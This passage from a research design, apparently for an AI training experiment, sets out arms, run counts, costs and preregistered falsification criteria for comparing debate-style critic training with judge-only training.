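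| Questions for choosing checkpoints | 500, never used for training or final scores |
| Test questions | 2,000 new problems, with four answers each from every trained model |
| Main measure | Accuracy of first answers at a distance from the starting model set in advance |
| Other measures, also set in advance | Peak and final accuracy, *T*, *F*, and the share of unfinished answers |
| Runs per model family | Eight each for debate and for judge-only training with matched updates, four for every other arm |
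| Uncertainty | Resample questions and runs together, and report each family separately as well as combined |

Six arms would need 32 runs per family, or 64 in all. At the open-model team's price of about $2.50 a step, 64 runs of 400 steps would cost around $64,000. Longer reasoning would raise the price, and arms without a critic would lower it.

| Arm | How it trains | Result that would count against debate |
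|---|---|---|
| Debate | The critic trains alongside the proposer | Accuracy falls at the same distance from the starting model as in judge-only training |
| Judge-only, matched updates | Same learning rate and number of solutions as debate | The whole 95% interval for debate's lead is below 1 point |
| Judge-only, matched computation | The critic's budget pays for more votes and longer judging | It equals or beats debate |
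| Static critic | The critic follows a prompt and never learns | It matches debate, so training the critic adds nothing |
| Shuffled verdicts | A full debate with rewards shuffled within each group | It gains as much as debate |
| Answer key | A program checks the final answer | None, but a small lead over judge-only training would mean the test had little room to show a benefit |
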